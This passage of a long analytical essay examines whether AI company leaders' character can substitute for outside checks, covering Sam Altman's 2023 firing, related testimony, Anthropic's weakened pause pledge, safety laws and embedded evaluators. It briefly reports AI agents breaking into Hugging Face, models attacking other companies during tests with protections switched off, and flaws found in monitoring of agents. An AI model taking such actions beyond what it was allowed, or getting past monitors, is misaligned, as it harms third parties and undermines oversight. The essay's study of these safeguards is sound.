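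This makes it hard to predict whether a particular leader would halt a particular training run. That would be a single decision, probably the largest of his life, and unlike almost everything in his record. He would be under the same kind of pressure as the late seminarians, because leaders in a race tend to believe they are late. But unlike Milgram's participants, who didn't know what was coming, he can decide years beforehand what he will do and tell people, which makes it more embarrassing to do something else.

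### The firing and the return

Sam Altman is the AI leader whose honesty his own colleagues have disputed most thoroughly, and much of their evidence is now public. In June 2023 he told a Bloomberg conference that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him, and the board fired him on 17 November.

Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders with no shares in the company, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. According to OpenAI's published statement (2023), they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman lost his position as chair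 of the board and resigned from the company a few hours later, as Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported.

In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. When he raised his concerns in 2023, the outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

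The board had not expected Altman to receive so much support. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, openly backed him. About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Sutskever recalled that the executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine her being right in extreme circumstances, but he thought she was definitely wrong in this case.

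He also testified that the board discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, both founders of Anthropic, joined a call about it. Sutskever opposed the idea. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were. On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

The employees' letter shows that they wanted the company to survive under Altman, but not that he had been candid with the board, since few of them would have seen the evidence. In November 2026 Altman attributed their support to having gathered people who cared about the same mission, and said it wasn't about him in particular, according to Infobae. That may well be true of many of them. But the employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the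 sale would probably have collapsed if the company had.

Sutskever had seen the evidence, and he signed the letter too. He later said he did it to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He was committed both to removing a chief executive he distrusted and to preserving OpenAI, and within days he could no longer do both. Signing was therefore not necessarily recanting under pressure, which Calhoun counts as a failure of integrity. Toner seems to have been readier to lose the company. Someone holding to a commitment despite a great loss might act that way, but so might a fanatic. On Calhoun's account, the difference is whether she and the other directors gave people reasons they could weigh, and the board's public explanation was one sentence long.

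### What the lawyers found

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The lawyers looked at more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 the board announced its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI published only a summary of the lawyers' report.

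According to the summary that OpenAI released, the lawyers found that the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. They also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer its concerns. They concluded that the board was entitled to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

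The summary leaves open whether Altman had been candid, which was the question in dispute, and both sides can quote from it. OpenAI can point out that the lawyers didn't think the board had to fire Altman, and that the board had judged him without a hearing. The old directors can point out that the lawyers found their public statement to be an accurate account of their reasons. But the directors could have described their reasons accurately and still been wrong to distrust Altman. A chief executive might also mislead his board several times without doing anything that obliges it to fire him.

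The finding about product safety is also easy to overinterpret. If a chief executive wrongly tells his directors that a safety panel has approved a new feature, they may decide that the feature is harmless and still be alarmed, because next time they will have to rely on his word about something harmful.

A company that has already reinstated its chief executive has an interest in reassuring findings, which is a good reason to publish the full report. But there is no evidence that the lawyers were biased. Sutskever said under oath that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who joined after the dismissal, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

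### The evidence behind the memo

Sutskever's deposition weakens his memo more than anything Altman has said about it. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. The memo alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran before OpenAI, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't ask Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's previous job. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

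Second-hand evidence can make a case look much stronger than it is. Suppose a colleague is three times as likely to report being misled by a chief executive who habitually deceives people as by one who is merely disorganised. If the two explanations start out equally likely, one report raises the probability of habitual deceit to 75%, and five independent reports raise it to more than 99%. But if five people all heard about the same incident from the same colleague, their accounts amount to one report, and the probability should stay at 75%.

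Some of the memo was first-hand. Sutskever said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had perceived that as lying. Sutskever's own lawyer objected before he could answer, and the questioning moved on. Altman might have been lying to one of them, or changed his mind between the two conversations, or been so eager to avoid an argument that he let each man hear what he wanted. Like the manager with two deputies, he could have meant well and still left both of them unable to rely on him.

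### The New Yorker investigation

On 6 April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They interviewed more than 100 people and obtained the memos, as well as documents Amodei wrote while at OpenAI. Some directors had taken the material as proof that Altman could not be trusted with the future of humanity, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

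In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview about the investigation, Marantz said the evidence was a pattern of small deceptions, with no single decisive piece. People in Silicon Valley had speculated for years that Sutskever must have discovered something terrible. Most of the people Marantz and Farrow spoke to who had worked with Altman said they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. Farrow said he didn't come away thinking of Altman as a villain. He thought Altman often believes what he is saying at the time and tends to want whatever the person in front of him wants.

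If Farrow is right, Altman is usually sincere, but his sincerity gives little assurance to the people who depend on him. Altman's own explanation is similar. He told the reporters that he avoids conflict and likes to please people, that this had caused problems, and that he had changed over the years. People on a call with the board after his dismissal recalled him saying, "I can't change my personality." Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #16* that Altman doesn't remember saying this but doesn't deny it.

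The table lists the main accusations, the strength of the evidence for each, and the replies. It draws on the deposition, WNYC Studios, Mowshowitz, and two articles that describe the remaining claims in more detail: IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* and Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

| Claim | Status | Reply |
|---|---|---|
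| Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board, and this was false | Alleged by Murati under oath, about her own conversation | Altman rejects testimony that he is dishonest |
| In late 2022 he told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a coming model, but it had not approved the most controversial ones | Alleged by Farrow, who says Toner asked for the paperwork | Covered only by Altman's general denial |
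| He told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things | Alleged by Sutskever under oath, first-hand | Covered only by the same denial |
| He lost his job at Y Combinator for similar behaviour | Alleged in Sutskever's memo, third-hand | Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, disputes the New Yorker's account of his departure |
| People at the top of OpenAI discussed offering human-level AI to rival governments, including China and Russia | Documented as an idea, which came to nothing | OpenAI says it was one of many ideas |
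| He claimed to be a table tennis champion, then played badly | Alleged by colleagues | Altman says it was probably a joke |

The claim about the safety panel is the most useful one because other people can check it. There should be paperwork showing whether the panel had approved those features. Murati's claim about the lawyers would also be fairly easy to settle by asking them. Her testimony doesn't independently confirm Sutskever's memo, since she was the source for much of the memo. But her testimony is first-hand, and she gave it knowing that lying would be a crime.

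Several people in the industry also told Farrow rumours about Altman's private life as if they were common knowledge. He investigated the rumours for months and found no evidence for them. He said Altman's rivals were spreading them, in some cases through intermediaries whom Musk had paid. Musk declined to be interviewed. Since a story can be widely repeated in the industry without evidence, even the better-supported accusations call for caution. How many people can describe an occasion when Altman lied to them matters more than how many repeat that he lies.

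Marantz raised a larger question about Altman's integrity. Altman recruited OpenAI's first researchers by telling them he feared AI could kill everyone, but in recent years he had written much more about its benefits. Marantz said Altman was lying either then or now. His interviewer, David Remnick, pointed out a third possibility, that Altman had changed his mind because of what researchers had learned. Marantz replied that Altman hadn't offered that explanation and had instead redefined the problem as something milder.

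Five months later, Altman was again telling interviewers and the UN Security Council that the danger was grave. His agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, so he had a good reason to sound more worried. Fear of AI had also become much more common among the people he was addressing, so his warnings could have reflected either the attack or a wish to match his audience's mood.

Some people also accused Altman of concealing his financial interests, according to Farrow. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, and in 2026 he called that decision a "big trust-destroying thing", according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. He told Shamani that it had confused people because it was so unlike the usual reasons for founding a company. His money comes mostly from investments in other firms, such as Stripe and the energy company Helion. If some of those firms benefit from OpenAI's decisions,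 he has a conflict of interest even without OpenAI shares, and it is harder for outsiders to see.

### The trial

Altman had to answer some of these accusations in court in May 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to run it as a charity. He wanted both men removed from their posts, and OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* (2026).

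Musk presented the 2023 dismissal as evidence that the board had noticed the same deceptions he had. Toner, testifying by video, attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight rather than to a single cause. Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman took the stand the next day and disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

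Musk's own record came up as well. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders once asked Musk what would happen to the company if he died while controlling it, and that Musk suggested control might pass to his children. Sutskever said Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt aggressive.

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out that most people had expected the case to depend on whether the jurors believed Musk or Altman. Because the suit was late, the jurors didn't have to decide that, or whether OpenAI's founders had broken promises to Musk. Altman's win therefore doesn't vindicate his honesty or refute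 Toner, Murati or Sutskever.

### What colleagues can know about a leader

The directors could prove that several senior people distrusted Altman and had written down their reasons, but the directors had not established that he lied. They could have come much closer by picking one documented incident, such as the safety panel's approvals, putting it to Altman in writing and recording his answer. If his answer was false, they could have told the staff what he had said and why it was untrue, without relying on a theory about his personality.

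The directors may have had reasons for keeping quiet. Small deceptions look petty when read one at a time, and explaining them might have exposed the people who complained. But Altman's supporters could tell investors that the board had fired him over something vague, and the directors gave investors nothing specific to counter this.

Toner's "pattern of behavior" was, in principle, better evidence than one dramatic lie would have been, because Epstein's argument implies that many incidents over several years reveal far more about a person's character than a single lie does. But the pattern is only meaningful if the incidents are independent and nobody has selected them for being bad. Sutskever was collecting evidence for a conclusion he had already reached, and much of it came from one person. A fair sample would also have included the times when Altman told his colleagues unwelcome truths.

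Investigating a powerful person fairly is difficult because fairness requires telling him about the accusations, which gives him a chance to interfere. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". This was sensible if Altman was as manipulative as the memo alleged. But if he wasn't, he lost the chance to correct the memo's mistakes, and the directors lost the chance to find out whether he was manipulative.

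Nearly everyone who has testified about Altman's character has a stake in how it is judged. Murati, Sutskever, Amodei and Musk all run competing AI companies. OpenAI's employees owned shares in it. Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI that has grown since he left, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had some reason to protect the company, which makes his testimony against its chief executive more credible. Some of the others may have become Altman's rivals because they distrusted him, so jealousy may not explain their criticism.

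After firing Altman, the board would also have had to find someone more trustworthy to replace him. By the time of his deposition, Sutskever had come to doubt that it could. He thought it would be very hard for a saintly person to end up in charge of human-level AI, because whoever gets there will almost certainly be good at handling power. He compared the choice to "choosing between different politicians".

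## Whether good character can replace outside checks

Voters want courts, auditors and another election because they expect to choose badly sometimes. AI company leaders face much weaker safeguards, meaning rules, bodies and procedures that limit what leaders can do regardless of what they want. Would this weakness matter if the right people were in charge?

### The case for relying on good people

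Laws are slow. New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025. The governor signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment became law the following March, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The law takes effect in January 2027, half a year after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People at the company had to decide within hours what to do about those agents. Wiblin agrees that there often won't be time to wait for legislation, but he concludes that outsiders should pressure the companies, not that they should trust the leaders.

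Companies can also game rules. California's law, SB 53, covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported estimates that only a few models exceeded this threshold. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. A leader could avoid the law by stopping training just short of the threshold, but wouldn't try to if they cared about the danger.

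Insiders also know more than outside investigators. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one of the researchers described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An engineer who had worked on the system for two years would have known where to look.

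The best evidence for relying on character is what people do voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, although no law or evaluator required it to and hardly anyone outside the company would have known if it hadn't.

Patients rely on a surgeon's character too, because she can cut corners in many ways that no inspector would notice. But they would still be alarmed to learn that she had no licence, that the hospital kept no records, and that she alone decided whether to investigate deaths on her operating table.

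### What this case assumes

A leader's character can replace outside checks only if the leader has sound judgement and good values that survive pressure, and the leader's successor has the same qualities. Outsiders also have to be able to recognise these qualities, or they would have no reason to trust that leader instead of someone worse.

If each of these five assumptions independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true. At 80% each, the chance would be 33%. The assumptions probably aren't independent, since a leader with good values is more likely to pick a good successor, and this would raise both figures somewhat.

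Many AI leaders probably want the technology to turn out well for everyone. But people with good values disagree about which risks are worth taking. One kind and honest person might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe to cure cancer ten years sooner, and another might refuse. Even if we know that a leader is kind, we don't know which choice they would make, or why everyone else should have to live with it.

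Even a long record of honesty is a poor guide to whether a leader would halt a training run at enormous cost.

Good people can also misjudge evidence. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI systems doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions badly. A company can write a report like that in good faith and still not see its weaknesses, which is a good reason to ask somebody else to review it.

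Insiders know more about their systems, but they also get used to them and can miss flaws that an outsider would notice. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. This weakens the claim that only insiders know enough to check them.

In August 2026, Hassabis handed day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu, and anyone who trusted the company because Hassabis ran it had to reconsider. Kavukcuoglu may be just as careful, but people who had spent years forming an opinion of Hassabis now need to form one of his successor. Any precaution that existed only because Hassabis insisted on it may also have ended when he stepped back.

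The weakest assumption is that outsiders can tell which leaders are careful. Suppose 70% of leaders are careful, and 90% of careful leaders and 80% of careless ones give impressive speeches about safety. Hearing such a speech should raise our confidence that a leader is careful from 70% to only about 72%, because careless leaders give these speeches almost as often.

The companies' own test results are more informative, but Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports doubts about those too. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the companies often run models internally with important safeguards off, so published tests may not reflect how the companies use the models. He did not link this to a particular incident, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted they had switched off some protections when their models attacked other companies during tests.

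Outsiders need access to an AI company to judge whether its leader is good enough to do without outside checks, and that access is itself an outside check.

### Designing for knaves

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that anyone designing a system of government should assume that every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. He thought it strange that this maxim could be true in politics when it was false as a description of people.

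His explanation fits companies well. People usually behave honestly because they care what others think of them. But someone who acts as part of a group can count on the group's approval for anything that helps it, so concern for his reputation no longer restrains him. The head of an AI company who releases a risky model ahead of a competitor may hear mostly praise from investors and employees.

James Madison made a similar argument in 1788, in the essay now called Federalist 51, which defended the proposed American constitution. If men were angels, he wrote, no government would be necessary. He wanted officials in each branch of government to have personal reasons to resist the other branches, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Such a check can work even if the people who operate it are as selfish as everyone else. An attorney general who sues an AI company to win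 votes can still uncover real negligence. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Musk called for AI companies to test each other's models before release, which seems to rely on similar reasoning. Competitors have a strong incentive to find faults in each other's models, but also an incentive to exaggerate them.

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey objected in 1997 that a constitution that treats people as knaves can crowd out their civic virtue. In a survey that he and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published that year, just over half of the residents of one Swiss region were willing to have nuclear waste stored nearby. When the interviewers added that parliament would compensate every resident, only about a quarter were willing. Many people had apparently seen accepting the waste as a duty, but judged it as a deal once they were offered money, and found the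 deal a bad one.

Control can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), one person decided how many of 120 points to give to another, who received double that amount. The recipient could require the giver to hand over at least 10 points or leave the choice entirely to him. Givers gave 23 points on average when they were free to choose and 17.5 when the minimum was imposed. If AI leaders react the same way, they may respond to a government that treats them as suspects by doing only what the law requires.

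But these are averages, which matter less when one careless company could cause a catastrophe. Suppose nine companies each run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and a tenth runs a 10% risk. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 11%. Suppose the government then introduces checks that cut the tenth company's risk to 1%, but annoy the other nine so much that they become more reckless and double their risk to 0.2% each. The overall chance still falls to about 3%.

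Frey's argument is therefore more useful as advice on what kind of checks to use. He thought people's motives suffer more when they feel controlled than when they feel supported. Airline pilots have to pass regular simulator tests, and this is unlikely to make them care less about landing safely. Requiring people to fill in many forms, with a small fine for missing one, is much more likely to make them cynical.

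A harder objection is that every check depends on honest people. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company may overlook things, and a director may be too fond of the chief executive to question him. Madison accepted this objection, telling Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788 that no theoretical checks could make the people secure if they had no virtue at all.

Still, relying on some honesty from several people is safer than relying on a great deal from one. If 20% of a leader's decisions are terrible and a board stops half of those, terrible decisions go through only 10% of the time. This works only if the board's failures are independent of the leader's. If he picks directors who always agree with him, the figure remains 20%. So we need to know who can use a safeguard against a leader, and whether the leader can change or remove it.

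### Who can actually stop a leader

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees gain, in stages, the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. They can't halt a training run, but the directors they choose could replace Amodei. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. There is no public record of the trust or the directors it chose overruling him.

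The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that runs OpenAI's business and can remove them. The Foundation's safety and security committee, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can hold back a release until the company makes it safer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments about these powers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so it can't quietly abolish them.

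But the two boards began with mostly the same members, including Altman. A director who had approved a model as a good product on one board would have to reject it as too dangerous on the other. Kolter is an exception, since he sat only on the Foundation's board. In November 2025 he declined to tell a reporter whether his committee had ever held back a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, outsiders can't tell whether nothing dangerous came before it or the committee is too lenient.

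Safety frameworks are company policies that set out which protections each dangerous capability requires. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. This is why OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, so a framework can affect a company's decisions. But OpenAI wrote the framework and can rewrite it. The 2025 update removed the danger of overly persuasive AI from the framework, and OpenAI said it would handle that danger through other policies.

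President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but gives no method for carrying it out, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Companies had made similar promises under President Biden, and 16 had accepted voluntary commitments by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

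The accord has had some effect. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI cited it when admitting outside assessors in November. But Altman had already promised in September to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that the company mentioned the vaguer accord and not Altman's pledge. A weak agreement can do harm if it lets a company feel it has kept its word after doing less than it promised.

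State laws are the only safeguards here that companies can't opt out of. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states are converging on a requirement to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of California's law requires what the major companies already claimed to do. This matters because a company that ignores its own framework or misleads the public about it now breaks the law.

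But the company still decides what to promise. Under California's law, a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes a leader for breaking a strict promise but not for replacing it with a lax one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company worth hundreds of billions might well treat that as a business expense, like the imaginary factory managers who polluted more when they faced a small fine.

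The New York legislature's original bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but amendments brought the law close to California's. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) explains that Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does. None of these laws gives an official the power to halt a training run.

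Older laws may prove stronger. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, claims that are not specific to AI. The attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press. If he wins, a judge could control how OpenAI tests its models, but only after an accident and a long case.

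| Safeguard | Who can use it | Who can change it | Has it stopped a leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, by choosing directors | Trustees with the company, or a large majority of shareholders | No known case |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its directors | Its directors, within the commitments to two states | An earlier board fired Altman in 2023, for less than a week |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Its members | The Foundation, within the same commitments | Unknown |
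| Safety frameworks | The company | The company | OpenAI's slowed Astra for about a month |
| White House accord | Nobody, in court | The people who signed it | No known case |
| State frontier laws | State officials, in court | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them | No known case |

The only clear case of anyone stopping an AI company leader against his will is the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman, which the board had to reverse within days. A board can have all the legal power it needs and still lose if employees and investors side with the chief executive.

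### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. The plan works because the crew decides when to untie him.

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its responsible scaling policy, its safety framework, to pause the training of more powerful models if their abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a weaker one, under which it would not necessarily stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety plans.

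Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its place in safety research. It had hoped its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but companies still had no binding agreement, and there was little support for one in Washington. It had also become clear that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which made a strict rule harder to apply.

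This is partly the replaceability argument again, and it is persuasive if a pause would only give the lead to a company with worse safeguards. Anthropic also announced and explained the change, so it did not deceive anyone.

But Anthropic could have foreseen most of these reasons in 2023, since competitors were always likely to continue and a pause was always going to be expensive. The promise was valuable because it was meant to hold under those conditions. Anthropic had kept the power to release itself from the promise, and it used that power when the pressure came.

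The new condition also depends on Anthropic's own judgement. In a close race, a company can nearly always believe that a competitor is about to overtake it. If several leading companies adopted the same policy, each could decide that it didn't have a significant lead, and none would ever have to pause.

Amodei's behaviour in the same week suggests that he doesn't give way whenever a commitment becomes hard to keep. The Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off unless it let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer, even though its new policy no longer contained the old promise.

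The same leader kept one expensive commitment and gave up another within days. He may have had good reasons for both decisions, but nobody outside the company could have predicted them from his character. People who had relied on the pause pledge could not enforce it and had nobody to appeal to.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

Amodei said in September 2026 that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position.

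Both companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. The companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, which an evaluator could carry to a competitor. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the details a company most wants to keep secret can also be the ones that show how dangerous a model is.

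On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz and Mother Jones describe in detail.

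| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrowly defined details, but no veto over findings | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
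| What the evaluator can do about it | Question the redaction in public | Explain how the redaction affects its conclusions |

Another restriction may matter more. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, and Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This sensibly avoids publishing office gossip. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager ignored an alert, no document recorded it, and OpenAI refused to confirm it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

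The other agreements vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. METR can set its own priorities while it studies OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than assessment. He is glad that OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones is harsher, although its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

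Anthropic's terms are better, but they don't apply to everyone. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

These agreements improved on what came before. After their trial review of OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had, so readers of the summary can't tell whether anything is missing.

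Companies may have innocent reasons for leaving passages out of public reports. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a version of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages missing from the public version, and still published its criticism. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements are useful because through them someone who has seen the secret material can tell everyone else whether it matters.

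Evaluators' own caution may be a greater danger to outside checks than redaction. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. But they also said that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator who depends on invitations has a reason to be polite, even if he is completely honest and the company never threatens him.

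Money creates a similar problem. Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* points out that AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them and hired away their staff. Its author, Vinh Nguyen, suggests that the companies fund an independent body to pay the evaluators. METR is less exposed than most because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, but it still uses access and computing credits from the companies. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the prospect of a similar offer may influence future assessors.

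Six people also can't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose methods draw on decades of experience. He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who runs another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both could be right, since a small team can find real problems in the material it reviews and still miss those in the material it doesn't reach.

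A more basic limit is that evaluators can't force companies to act on their findings. METR concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about its own risks, and no rule required the company to stop or change course in response. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing needs to be combined with other tools, such as a duty to fix the problems testers find. OpenAI has backed a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, that would require companies to admit embedded evaluators. That would end evaluators' dependence on invitations, but a company could still carry on after a damning report unless the law also specified what had to happen next.

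### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, would have partly done this. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluators only if the payment didn't affect their independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft set out proposals the company had been making openly to legislators since June.

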